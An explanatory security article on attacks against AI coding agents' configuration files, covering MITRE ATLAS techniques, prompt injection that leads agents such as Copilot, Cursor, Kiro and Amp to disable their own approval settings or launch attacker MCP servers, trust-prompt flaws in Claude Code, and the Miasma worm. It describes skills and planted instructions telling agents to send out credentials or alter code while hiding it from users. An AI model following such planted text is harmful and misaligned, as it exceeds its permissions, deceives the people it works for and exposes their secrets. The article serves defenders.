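# Modifying and Stealing Credentials from AI Agent Configuration Files

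## What agent configuration contains and why attackers want it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit a project's files, run commands and call outside services. Agent configuration consists of the files and settings that define an agent's instructions, tools, permissions, endpoints and credentials. It determines what the agent may do and with whose authority. Most of these files are plain text that anyone with access can open in an ordinary editor.

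Attackers can change an agent's configuration files to control the agent, or read them to steal its secrets, which are values such as API keys, passwords and tokens that prove the right to use a service. The American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *ATLAS* (2026), lists changing and reading the configuration as separate techniques.

### From launch to the first tool call

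Suppose a developer at a payments company uses a fictional coding agent called Wren. Its behavior follows the official documentation for Claude Code and Codex, though the order of the middle steps varies by product.

The developer has just copied a colleague's project from a code-hosting site and starts Wren inside it. The project folder is now Wren's workspace, the folder where a coding agent works, and it may hold its own configuration. Wren has to find out how far the project extends. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex does this by searching upward from the current folder until it finds a marker of the project's root, picking up project settings and instruction files along the way.

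A stranger could have written those files, so Wren shows a trust prompt, a request for approval that appears before an agent or editor accepts a folder's configuration. The developer approves the configuration. Claude Code shows a trust prompt on the first run in a codebase and again for new tool servers, but Anthropic disables the check when the program runs non-interactively, as it does in scripts.

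Wren now loads its approval settings, which specify the actions that need the user's consent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can read and search files freely by default but needs approval for shell commands and file edits. Codex combines an approval policy with a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. The settings for Wren's project add one rule that lets the test command run without approval.

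The project also contains a hook, a command in the configuration that runs automatically at a set event. This one checks for the right software versions at the start of every session. Wren runs it without any involvement from the model. Anthropic's Claude Code offers hooks at the start and end of a session, at each turn of the conversation, and before and after nearly every tool call.

Wren connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. The project declares two MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent. One is a local program that queries the company's test database, so its declaration gives the command that starts it. The other is a remote bug tracker, so its declaration gives a web address. The first declaration also contains the database password, because a colleague found that putting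 it there was the quickest way to make the connection work.

Wren also reads the project's instruction file, a text file such as AGENTS.md that an agent reads as standing guidance. This one names a code formatter and warns against editing the billing folder. Next to it is a skill for preparing a release. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. The model receives all this text along with the developer's request, so instruction files are well suited to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the model follows it as an instruction.

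To reach the model, Wren needs an endpoint (the network address that receives its requests) and a secret to send there. It can read an API key from a setting or the environment, or run a small helper program that fetches a token. Codex supports such helpers for custom model providers. An API key used this way is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, from any machine. Whoever runs the endpoint receives the key along with the developer's prompt and code. Users who sign in through a browser often also have a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that can be exchanged for new access tokens.

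The developer asks Wren to repair a failing test, and the model replies with a request to run the test suite. Wren checks the command against its approval settings, finds the project's rule and runs the tests without asking. If no rule had matched, Wren would have asked the developer first. Answering "don't ask again" would have changed the configuration, because Claude Code saves that answer as a new rule in the developer's personal file for the project.

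Before the model chose its first action, which was to run the tests, Wren had started two programs named in text files and sent a secret across the network.

### User, project and administrator settings

Wren's settings came from several files with different owners. User settings belong to one person and apply in all of that person's projects. Project settings are stored in the workspace, and if a team commits them to version control, everyone who copies the project gets them. Administrator settings come from the organisation. When two files set the same value, an order of precedence determines which one the agent uses. The table gives the order for Claude Code, from Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, and for Codex, from OpenAI's *Config basics* as it stood in May 2026.

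| Precedence | Claude Code | Codex |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Highest | Administrator ("managed") settings | Command-line options |
| | Command-line settings for one session | A named profile that the user selects |
| | The user's personal settings for this project | Project settings, with the file nearest the working folder first |
| | Shared project settings | User settings |
| Lowest | User settings | System-wide settings, above the built-in defaults |

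Codex keeps administrators' rules outside this order. An organisation can write requirements that forbid certain values, such as a policy of never asking for approval. It can also list permitted MCP servers. Codex then enables a server only if both its name and its identity match an entry, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*.

In both products, project settings override user settings. This helps a team that wants everyone on the same model or formatter, but it is a security problem because a file that arrived with a download takes precedence over one the user wrote. Both companies address this by making exceptions for certain settings. Anthropic publishes a list of which files may set each setting. Before version 2.1.257, any settings file could turn on the Claude Code mode that bypasses permission prompts, but a project's files no longer can. Codex ignores project settings that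 would redirect credentials, change how it authenticates to a model provider or run notification commands, and it prints a warning when it finds them.

Precedence also applies only to single values. Claude Code merges lists, so each file can add entries but cannot remove another file's. A project can therefore add to the commands that run without confirmation, unless the organisation has decided that only its own permission rules count. This is partly offset because rules that allow actions, and most environment variables, take effect only after the user trusts the folder, while rules that deny an action or require confirmation apply as soon as Claude Code reads them. For a few restrictive settings, a stricter value from a lower level also overrides the administrator's.

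A Claude Code cloud session works on a fresh copy of the repository, so it reads neither the user's personal settings nor an administrator's settings file on the laptop. It does read the shared project file if the session has a single repository. Administrator settings that the organisation delivers from Anthropic's servers also still apply.

### Files that execute, instruct, connect and extend

Sorting configuration by owner shows whose setting takes precedence. To show what a hostile file could do, *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) sorts it by effect instead. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra work on threat intelligence at Google, and their examples are files that people submitted to VirusTotal, Google's service for scanning suspicious files.

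Some configuration files run commands during ordinary work, such as opening a project, starting a debugger or rebuilding a container. In an example from Google, a supposed coding challenge contained a task file that led to the download and execution of outside code when a developer opened the folder in an editor. Security products failed to detect the file for several days after it was submitted on 19 March 2026. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, confirmed that it was malicious, and Google associates the file with a threat actor it tracks.

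Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, similar files and skills, give an agent standing guidance. Attackers can exploit them without writing exploit code. One skill instructed the agent to send API keys, tokens and configuration files to an outside address as "maintenance" and advised it not to mention this to the user. The skill had circulated for nearly two months without a single detection.

The files that connect an agent to other systems define its permissions, tool servers, hooks and endpoints. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra show two settings files that each replace Anthropic's address with a third-party proxy's, which sends prompts and source code to the proxy's operator. This evidence is weaker than the task file. Both settings files include an API key, so they could as easily be setup files from a discount reseller as traps, though either way the developer's code goes to an unknown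 party. Google's suspicion rests largely on one proxy's operator, which has no verifiable legal entity and accepts only cryptocurrency.

Add-ons for editors and browsers are third-party code that often has broad access to local files and credentials. The sample was an editor extension containing an old piece of protest software, which was more a nuisance than a tool for theft, but scanners still had not flagged it more than a week after its submission.

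The four categories overlap. Google's scheme groups hooks with the files that connect, although a hook's purpose is to execute a command. A skill that includes scripts both instructs and executes, and Claude Code's shared project file can hold permissions, hooks, plugins and environment variables. The scheme works best when a reviewer checks each file against all four categories, since stopping at the first match can miss the file's other functions.

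### The two ATLAS techniques

ATLAS describes what an adversary does with the files that Google's scheme describes, and gives each technique an identifier that defenders can use in reports and detection rules.

In Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081), an adversary changes the configuration files for agents on a system. The change may affect the system prompt (the agent's basic instructions), its knowledge sources or its tool settings. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* lists three possible results: the attacker redirects outputs or tools to a malicious service, plants covert instructions that send data out, or weakens the controls that normally restrain the agent. The definition highlights settings that keep a human in the loop, since an attacker who switches those off can have the agent take harmful actions without approval.

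In Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083), an adversary takes credentials for other tools or services from an agent's configuration. These are API keys, tokens and database connection strings. MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* notes that secret managers and encrypted vaults exist, but that people often store credentials somewhere less protected because it makes deployment easier.

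Both entries were among 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added on 30 September 2025 in collaboration with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The same release introduced a maturity rating for the evidence behind each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise (an attack that the defender has authorised) or in a demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

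In release 2026.07, MITRE rates both techniques Demonstrated. A neighbouring entry, in which an attacker uses an agent's own tools to send data out, is already rated Realized. ATLAS has moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so a rating can change quickly.

The Demonstrated rating seems slightly at odds with Google's task file, which a tracked actor had apparently put into circulation by March, but the two can be reconciled. AML.T0081 covers configuration changes on a victim's system, while the task file arrived ready-made in a new project, and a sample on VirusTotal does not prove that anyone fell for it. Still, the rating reflects the evidence MITRE has catalogued, not how often attacks occur, so it is safer to read it as a minimum.

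### Why configuration is worth attacking

A prompt injection in a web page may affect only one conversation, but if the attacker can use it to add a line to the agent's configuration, that line affects every session until somebody finds it. The change may also take effect in the current session, because Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits while it runs, including edits to permissions, hooks and the helpers that fetch credentials.

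One file may also govern several agents. AGENTS.md is a shared convention read by Codex, Mistral's coding agent Vibe, and IBM's agent Bob. According to IBM's *Workspace trust* and Mistral's documentation, Bob and Vibe read the file only if the user trusts the folder. Vibe also accepts skills in a common format not tied to Mistral. A malicious instruction in such a file can reach agents from competing companies and, once someone commits it, the machines of all colleagues who copy the project.

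Agent configuration can also start programs, through hooks, declarations of local MCP servers, and settings that name a credential helper. A colleague who would study a new script line by line may approve a change to a settings file with little scrutiny because it looks like a matter of preference. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report that malicious settings and instruction files are often valid in form, so products that look for known signatures frequently miss them. Google has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a tool that analyses such files by meaning, but the undetected samples support it.

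Agent configuration attracts thieves because it keeps secrets beside a description of what they open. Someone who finds a stray password in a document has to guess where it belongs, whereas the declaration of Wren's database server gives the address, account and password together, and the instruction file may well explain what the database is for. Claude Code keeps the user's sign-in session, the MCP server declarations and the record of trusted folders in a single file that it writes itself. The description is valuable even without the secret. MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* treats the search for an agent's tools and services as a separate technique, and notes that an attacker can sometimes just ask the agent what tools it has.

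A stolen secret's value depends on how long it works. Revocation means disabling a secret before it expires, and rotation means replacing it with a new one and disabling the old one. If the owner does neither, a thief can keep using a long-lived bearer token just as the agent does. Secrets do not have to be stored in configuration files, however. Codex can keep its own login in the operating system's keychain, and an organisation can use a credential broker, a trusted component that adds a secret to an agent's request so that the agent never holds it. An intruder who reads the configuration can then still learn what the agent can reach, but will not find those secrets there.

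### Four attacker positions

What an attacker can do with configuration depends on where the attacker stands at the start.

The attacker with the least access can only write text that the agent reads, such as a web page, bug report or email, and cannot touch the victim's files directly. The attack relies on prompt injection, so it works only if the model follows the planted text and the agent's approval settings allow the resulting action. Configuration gives this attacker a way to gain more access, because planted text can lead an agent that edits its own settings to add permissions or commands.

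An attacker who supplies a project or package can write the agent's configuration directly, because the victim downloads it with the code. The attacker doesn't need to manipulate the model before a hook runs. The obstacles are the trust prompt and the settings that an agent refuses to accept from a project. The trust prompt works only if the user pays attention to it, and it appears when the user wants to start work.

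Code running on the victim's machine under the victim's account can usually read and change whatever the victim can. Infostealers, malware that collects passwords, tokens and chosen files and sends them to its operator, have this access. User settings load without a trust prompt, so the prompt doesn't stop an attacker who changes them. Administrator settings in a protected system folder are harder to change, unless the victim has administrator rights. An attacker who already runs programs on the machine could tamper with much else, but agent configuration offers secrets to steal and a place to persist inside software that the victim expects to read files, run commands and contact the network.

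An attacker can steal credentials from published configuration files without any contact with the victim. Developers publish these files with their projects, sometimes with live secrets in them, and anyone can download them. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* lists collecting such files as a technique of its own, with system prompts, tool settings, skills and deployment settings among the targets. This attacker can't change anything on the victim's machine, but can use any bearer token in the files from anywhere.

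Attackers move between these positions. A supplier whose package runs a script during installation has code on the machine from then on. A reader who finds a key with write access to a repository becomes a supplier to everyone who uses that repository.

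## Attacks that make an agent rewrite its own settings

An attacker who can only plant text has to get the agent to change files, and coding agents change files routinely as part of their work. In 2025, several security researchers showed that planted text could lead popular coding agents to edit the settings that limited them, allowing the attacker's commands to run on the developer's machine.

### From planted text to a changed setting

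Suppose a stranger files a bug report in a tracker that the fictional agent Wren reads through an MCP server. The report describes a plausible fault and, further down, contains instructions meant for the model. When the developer asks Wren to look into the fault, the model receives the whole report. If it follows the planted instructions, it requests an edit to a settings file in the project. Wren saves the edit without asking the developer, as many agents do with project files. Once the new setting takes effect, Wren can do something that previously needed the developer's consent.

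The effect of the attack depends on which setting it changes. An attacker can weaken an approval setting by turning off confirmation or by adding commands to the list that run without it. Wren will then run the affected commands without asking the developer, but the planted text still has to get the model to request one. Adding a tool declaration takes one step fewer, because the attacker can name any program as a local MCP server's start command and the agent launches it when it loads the file. Rules about which shell commands need approval may not prevent this, because the agent starts the program as a tool server.

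Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, was vulnerable to both. Security researcher Johann Rehberger, who publishes as Embrace The Red, found the flaw in early July 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Amp kept its approved commands and MCP declarations in the user's settings file for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and could write to that file without approval. Rehberger put an instruction in a comment in a small program. When Amp processed the program, it added the MCP server described in the comment and immediately started it.

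An attacker can also target the editor's settings instead of the agent's. Some editor settings give the location of a helper program, such as a checker for a programming language, and an attacker can point them at a malicious file. Security researcher Ari Marzouk found over 30 flaws in AI coding products in about six months, including some of this kind. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the makers of these products had left the underlying editor out of their threat models because its features had been there for years and seemed safe.

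The model doesn't always follow planted text, but an attacker who plants it on a public page can fail many times and still succeed. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* reports that models often ignored such instructions at first, but that a researcher could mislead even the 2025 models GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with suitable wording. In July 2026, Fishbein reported in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* that a similar attack on Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor, worked within one or two attempts in tests.

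### Why permission to edit becomes permission to run commands

An agent that may edit every file in a project folder can start programs, even if its user has never allowed it to run a command. The folder often contains settings files, and the agent or editor acts on their contents without waiting for anyone to run them. A bad change to source code, by contrast, does nothing until somebody runs the code, so the developer can inspect the change first and undo it.

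Reviewing edits after they are saved does not prevent these attacks. A GitHub researcher examined how Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, saved edits in VS Code. Copilot's editing tool wrote each change to disk before VS Code asked the user to keep or undo it, and VS Code reloaded its settings and MCP declarations whenever those files changed. In the researcher's test, an instruction in a GitHub issue led Copilot to change the command that started an MCP server. The new command opened the calculator, a common harmless stand-in for malware, before the researcher could respond.

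GitHub says the agent saves edits immediately by design, because it works through several files step by step. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found the same weakness in Cursor, an AI code editor. SC Media reported that a changed MCP declaration took effect in Cursor even if the user rejected the edit.

Some agents were less exposed than others, since an editor can show a proposed change before writing it. That would protect users who read each proposal, but it would also bring back the interruptions that automatic editing was meant to avoid.

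### Eight coding agents in 2025

The broadest test of these weaknesses is in *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), from KAIST, a university in South Korea. The researchers examined eight widely used coding agents, each of which was either a VS Code extension or built into its own editor or application. They placed a proxy between the agent and the model to record messages, sent prompts designed to trigger each of the agent's tools, and watched for changes to the workspace's configuration. They also studied the agents' code, which they reverse engineered when the vendor had not published it.

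The threat model includes two attackers. One controls files inside the workspace, perhaps through a third-party module. The other has no access to the machine and must wait for the user or agent to fetch something malicious, such as a web page.

Lee and colleagues identified 15 security issues and combined them to run commands of their choice through five of the eight agents. Through four of those five, they could also steal files from anywhere on the machine. The attacks worked with default settings and without prompting the user for approval, but the user still had to start a task that exposed the agent to the planted text.

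Two of the 15 issues involved overwriting configuration. The agent that the study calls A1 stored its approval setting in the workspace, where its editing tool could change it. In the full attack, the user asked A1 to fetch a web page containing planted instructions. A1 overwrote the setting, which disabled confirmation for every tool, and then ran a command from the page. A2 did not restrict edits to the workspace file containing the commands that start MCP servers, so an attacker could insert a command that would run when the agent started the server.

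Two other attacks did not rely on the agent changing its own settings, so protecting the settings files would not have stopped them. A3 let the model decide whether a command needed approval, so planted text could make it decide that none was needed. The researchers put that text in a file name, which A3 sent to the model as part of a folder listing. To steal data through A2, they had it read an API key from a file outside the project and draw a diagram containing an image. The image's web address included the key, so drawing the diagram sent the key to the attacker's server.

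The study omits the products' names because vendors were still dealing with the reports. A1 is very probably Copilot, since the approval setting in the attack has the same name as the one Rehberger had found in Copilot. Vendors already had reports of both overwriting issues. When the study appeared in September 2025, vendors had fixed two of the 15 issues with CVE identifiers (public reference numbers for software flaws). Both concerned how agents parse commands. Vendors had also dismissed some other reports as intended behavior, largely because the user starts the task that exposes the agent.

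The counts of five and four therefore apply to the products as they were in 2025, and vendors have since changed several of them. The histories of Copilot, Cursor and Kiro show what those changes achieved against the overwriting attacks.

### The Copilot flaw and its successor

Rehberger noticed that Copilot could create and change files in the workspace without approval, so he looked for a project setting that would give it more power. He found an experimental setting in the ordinary version of VS Code that turned off all confirmations. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how planted text could make the agent turn on this setting and then run a command on Windows, macOS or Linux.

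He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and later told him it was already tracking the problem. GitHub's researcher had run the calculator test in late May, and Marzouk and Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had each found the approval flaw independently. Microsoft released a fix on 12 August 2025 under the identifier CVE-2025-53773.

MITRE's public entry, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, but Rehberger demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, a separate Microsoft product. An organisation that searches vulnerability records only for VS Code could miss it.

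After these reports, VS Code stopped the agent from silently editing files outside the workspace. Version 1.104, released on 11 September according to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), added a broader protection. According to GitHub (2025), Copilot now asked before editing certain sensitive files inside the project, and users could choose which file patterns required confirmation. This blocked the silent edit in Rehberger's attack, but the settings stayed in the project, so the defence depended on VS Code recognising every sensitive file, however the agent wrote its path.

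In November 2025, Microsoft disclosed two flaws that could bypass VS Code's sensitive-file protections. It attributed CVE-2025-62453 to improper validation of AI output and CVE-2025-62449 to path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the permitted folder.

CVE-2025-64660, published on 20 November, involved a different file. VS Code lets a developer combine several folders into one workspace, and the file that defines the workspace can also hold settings. The Hacker News reported that planted text could lead Copilot to edit this file and override the workspace's settings, which again let an attacker run code. By default, agents could edit files in the workspace without approval, so the user did not have to confirm the change or reopen the project.

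Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) credits Marzouk and two other researchers with the discovery. In the attack it describes, an attacker places a malicious file in a repository, and a user trusts it and asks Copilot for help. The advisory classifies the flaw as improper access control but does not explain the repair, so it is unclear whether Microsoft added one more file to the protected list or changed how the list works. The August fix had dealt with one route to the settings but left another open for three months.

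Another path-traversal flaw in Copilot's chat extension followed in June 2026. stack.watch's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) records that the flaw could bypass a security feature but does not specify which one.

By December 2026, Microsoft had removed part of the cause. Copilot sessions now use the rules in the user's settings, and ignore those in the workspace, when deciding which terminal commands can run without confirmation, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. An agent following planted text can no longer loosen those rules by editing a project file. VS Code's older way of running agents, which Microsoft calls the Local harness, still applies workspace rules, but Microsoft plans to remove it in February 2027.

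Tool declarations have changed less. Once a user trusts a project, VS Code can start the project's declared MCP servers without a separate trust prompt. This makes the confirmation before a sensitive edit very important. According to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, that confirmation doesn't guarantee protection against changes made through commands or other tools, and modes that approve actions automatically can bypass it. VS Code may also save an edit before the user reviews it.

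### Cursor's protected files

Before researchers reported their attacks, Cursor already required approval for its agent to edit an existing dotfile (a file whose name starts with a full stop and which often holds settings), but not to create a new one. A project with no MCP file was therefore easier to attack than a project that already had one.

*Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (MITRE, 2025) covers CVE-2025-54135, in which the agent creates an MCP file that starts the attacker's program. *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (MITRE, 2025) covers CVE-2025-54130, in which the agent creates an editor settings file instead. Aim Labs reported the MCP flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor fixed both flaws in the same version. The table gives the severity scores (out of 10) and first fixed versions for the four main flaws in Copilot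 and Cursor.

| Flaw | File the agent could change | Severity | First fixed version |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| CVE-2025-53773 (Copilot) | Project settings | 7.8 | Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12 |
| CVE-2025-54130 (Cursor) | New editor settings file | 7.5 | Cursor 1.3.9 |
| CVE-2025-54135 (Cursor) | New MCP file | 8.6 | Cursor 1.3.9 |
| CVE-2025-64660 (Copilot) | Multi-folder workspace file | 8.0 | VS Code 1.106.2 |

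The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the first three when it assessed them within a day or so of publication, and Microsoft knew of none for the fourth. This is consistent with MITRE's Demonstrated rating for changes in agent configuration.

The Cursor repair closed the gap between creating and editing a file, but the protection still depended on matching file names. Windows and macOS usually treat capital and lowercase letters in file names as equivalent, but Cursor's check did not. An attacker could therefore plant text that referred to a protected file with different capitalization, and the agent would change the file without asking. MITRE (2025) lists this flaw as CVE-2025-59944. Lakera, an AI security company, reports that version 1.7 fixed it by converting paths to a standard form and ignoring case when comparing them.

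Cursor also had its own version of the multi-folder problem, CVE-2025-61590. Each repair worked within its scope, but the agent could still write to the folder that held its settings, and a list of exceptions still had to catch the dangerous edits. Other vendors use such lists too. According to *Permission modes*, a page in the data company Snowflake's documentation, its coding agent approves most edits automatically but requires consent for editor settings, workspace files and several other types.

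### Settings outside the project

A more thorough repair is to store security settings where the agent cannot write. Amazon took a step toward this with Kiro. Kiro had kept its list of approved commands in a workspace file that its agent could edit without asking, so an attacker could plant text that got the agent to approve every command. By 5 August 2025, Amazon had moved the list to the user's profile, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*.

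The Amp case had already shown that the new location does not protect the settings by itself. Amp kept its settings in the user's private folder, which Rehberger considers good practice because most agents can only write inside the project. But Amp could write outside the project without approval. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within days, but Rehberger does not say whether it restricted Amp's file writes in general or protected only the settings file.

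Kiro then had the same problem with a different file. Nicole Fishbein of the security company Intezer and Eran Segal of Kodem Security found that Kiro's agent could edit the user's MCP settings without approval, although Kiro protected other paths. They placed instructions on a web page in text too small and pale for a person to notice. The developer approved fetching the page, and Kiro then changed its MCP settings and started the program the page described. Kiro sometimes displayed a warning that the MCP configuration had changed and asked for approval, but it loaded the new configuration whatever the user answered.

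Fishbein and Segal reported this on 11 February 2026. Amazon told them on 3 April that it had released a fix, and they confirmed that version 0.11.130 was no longer vulnerable. Amazon assigned no CVE identifier to this flaw or to the one from 2025, so organisations that track flaws by identifier would have found no entry for either.

Moving the approved commands closed one route, but the agent could still write to a file that starts programs. To fix the underlying problem, a vendor has to deny the agent write access to every file that can extend its powers, and enforce this outside the model, for example with write protection or a sandbox. Asking the user to confirm changes is weaker, but it can work if the agent waits for the answer before it saves or loads anything.

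Developers who run several agents have a further problem, because the agents often keep their settings in the same project folder. Rehberger warned that one agent could approve commands or add MCP servers for another. Willison (2025) judged that sensible agents had stopped changing their own settings by September 2025, but that a second agent in the same environment could make the attack possible again. A vendor that protects only its own product's files does not prevent this.

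## Hostile configuration delivered by projects, packages and downloads

When hostile configuration arrives with a project, package or download, usually only the trust prompt stands between the file's arrival and its effect.

Suppose the developer who uses Wren copies a small invoicing library from a code-hosting site. The library's folder contains a settings file with a hook, and a declaration for an MCP server named after a popular testing tool. Wren finds both when it starts and asks whether the developer trusts the folder. The developer wants to read the code and says yes, so Wren runs the hook and starts the server, while the developer sees only the usual welcome message. Both run with the developer's access to the disk and network, so they can read keys that belong to other projects.

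The prompt can fail if Wren acts on the files before the developer answers, or if the answer covers more than the developer realises.

### Projects and packages as carriers

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes several ways attackers can get such a folder onto a developer's machine: useful-looking decoy projects, pull requests that combine hostile settings with a real code change, and company repositories that an attacker reaches through one compromised account. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and maintainers have to look at proposals from strangers.

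A package can also write hostile configuration once its code runs. NVIDIA published a proof of concept in which a malicious library creates an AGENTS.md file if it detects that it is running under Codex. The file contains instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the developer's programs and omit the change from its summaries. The attacker can already execute commands through the library, but the instruction file adds a way to put changes into the developer's own code under the agent's name.

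### Checks that came too late

In a blog post about Claude Code, Crosley describes the fixed order in which a safe agent loads its configuration. The agent first reads the user's settings, then checks whether the user has trusted the folder, and asks whether to trust it if not. It reads the project's settings and runs the project's hooks only after that. Several flaws in Claude Code came from steps that happened too early.

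Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, first tested a hook in a project's settings that opened the calculator at the start of a session. When they started Claude Code and accepted the trust prompt, the calculator opened immediately. They had expected a second prompt, because Claude Code normally asked before it ran a shell command and the trust prompt described files running "with your permission". They reported the flaw on 21 July 2025. On 26 August, Anthropic completed a fix that added a more explicit warning when a user opens a project with untrusted configuration. It published an advisory three days later.

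In that test, the prompt appeared before the code ran, but accepting it approved too much. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reports, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, of code that ran before the user had consented to anything. Its main example is a hook in a repository that a developer copied to review a pull request. Anthropic doesn't identify the reports, so the example may not be Check Point's. The timing affects the repair, because a better warning can't stop a hook that has already run.

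Check Point's second finding was that a project could run commands before the user answered the trust prompt. The new warning mentioned that a project's MCP declarations could run commands, so Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way around it. They found two settings that approve a project's MCP servers automatically, one for all servers and one for servers listed by name. Teams use these settings to spare colleagues the setup, but a project's own settings file could contain them, so a project could approve its own servers. When the researchers started Claude Code in such a project, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before they had answered it.

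This flaw is CVE-2025-59536. Check Point reported it on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September and published the CVE on 3 October. Claude Code now does not start the servers until the user approves, regardless of the project's settings. Check Point withheld the details of both flaws until 25 February 2026, along with the details of a third, which sent the user's API key to an address set in the project.

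In March 2026, Anthropic fixed another flaw that took effect before the user had trusted a project. Claude Code read the project's settings before it checked for trust, so a project could pass the trust check without the prompt appearing by requesting the mode that bypasses permissions. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, version 2.1.53 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-33068. Anthropic concluded from its three reports that an agent should not read a project's configuration until the user has accepted the folder, and should treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

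### Cursor's approval of a name

Even when an approval prompt appears in time, the approval can extend to a command the user did not review. Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server in a project once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied this approval to the server's name and did not check whether the server's command had changed.

An attacker with write access to a shared repository could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor ran the new command without asking when the colleague next synchronised the project and each time they opened it. In a test, this gave the researchers lasting remote access to the machine. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10 and quotes Cursor's advisory, which says an attacker could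 also edit the approved file directly on the victim's machine.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3. The release notes didn't mention the fix, but Charikov and colleagues confirmed it in their own tests. Any change to a declaration, even an added space, now triggers the approval prompt again.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Details published |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cursor, changed MCP command (CVE-2025-54136) | 16 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 |
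| Claude Code, project hooks | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 25 February 2026 |
| Claude Code, MCP servers before consent (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 25 February 2026 |

### What users see before they accept

After these repairs, a hostile project generally needed the user's consent. In May 2026, Adversa AI, an AI security testing company, examined what that consent covered. It built a project that declared and pre-approved an MCP server, then opened the project in the command-line versions of four agents. All four started the server as soon as the user trusted the folder, and all four preselected the answer that granted trust, so the user only had to press Enter once.

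| Agent | Prompt mentions MCP servers | Prompt lists each server |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt warned that the project's MCP file could run code, and it let users trust the folder with its MCP servers switched off. Anthropic replaced this with a general question about whether the user had created the project or trusted it. The new text mentions reading, editing and executing files "here", but an MCP server can access any file the user can.

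A careful user might inspect the project before answering, but that takes some knowledge because an attacker can put the whole program inside the server's declaration, leaving no separate script to find. The attacker can also include the settings file that Claude Code reserves for a user's personal choices in a project. This file overrides the shared project file, and Adversa AI found that the user need not have created it.

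According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code skips its separate prompt for MCP servers in some kinds of session. The settings in Adversa AI's test preset the answer to that prompt.

Claude Code skips the trust prompt in automated builds, and Anthropic's official add-on for GitHub's build system also enables a project's MCP servers automatically. An attacker therefore only needs to declare a malicious server in the project's configuration. When Adversa AI tested this on its own repository, the server sent the build machine's environment variables, including a fake secret planted for the test, to an outside address within seconds. In a real project, a stranger's pull request could do the same if the build ran the agent on it.

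### The coding challenge and the skills

Attackers were using configuration files before Adversa AI ran its comparison. In the supposed coding challenge that Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra reported, the task file fetched its code from GitHub's text-sharing service, ran it in memory and hid the details from the user. Some of the fetched files posed as NVIDIA software. Google found strong similarities to campaigns that analysts often attribute to North Korea, in which attackers send technical tests to IT professionals.

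A job applicant has a good reason to trust such a folder, since refusing might mean failing the test. To answer the trust prompt, the applicant has to judge the sender, and the attacker has already prepared a convincing false identity.

The credential-stealing skill in the same study relies on the model instead. Its text justified the secrecy on the grounds that telling the user "may cause confusion about the security process". A second skill contained systematic instructions for an agent to steal credentials and gain higher privileges on Windows. Its author had added a disclaimer restricting it to authorised use, and only a few security products flagged it.

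Since the start of 2026, Google has seen a steady rise in submitted skill files with risky or malicious instructions, though it says not all of them were harmful.

### How Miasma used configuration to spread

The Miasma worm is much stronger evidence of use than samples on VirusTotal, because it put agent configuration into other people's repositories. Miasma, which is related to the earlier Shai-Hulud worm, steals developers' credentials and uses them to copy itself into whatever those credentials can change. On 3 June 2026 it spread by publishing 57 malicious packages to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and by directly attacking source repositories on GitHub. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* documents the GitHub attack in detail.

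On the second route, the worm pushed a commit with a message about updating dependencies. The commit updated none. It added a large disguised program and five ways to start it:

- a hook that Claude Code runs at the start of a session
- the same hook for Gemini CLI
- a standing rule that tells Cursor's agent to run the program as project setup
- a task that VS Code runs when someone opens the folder
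- a test command that starts the program, including on automated build machines
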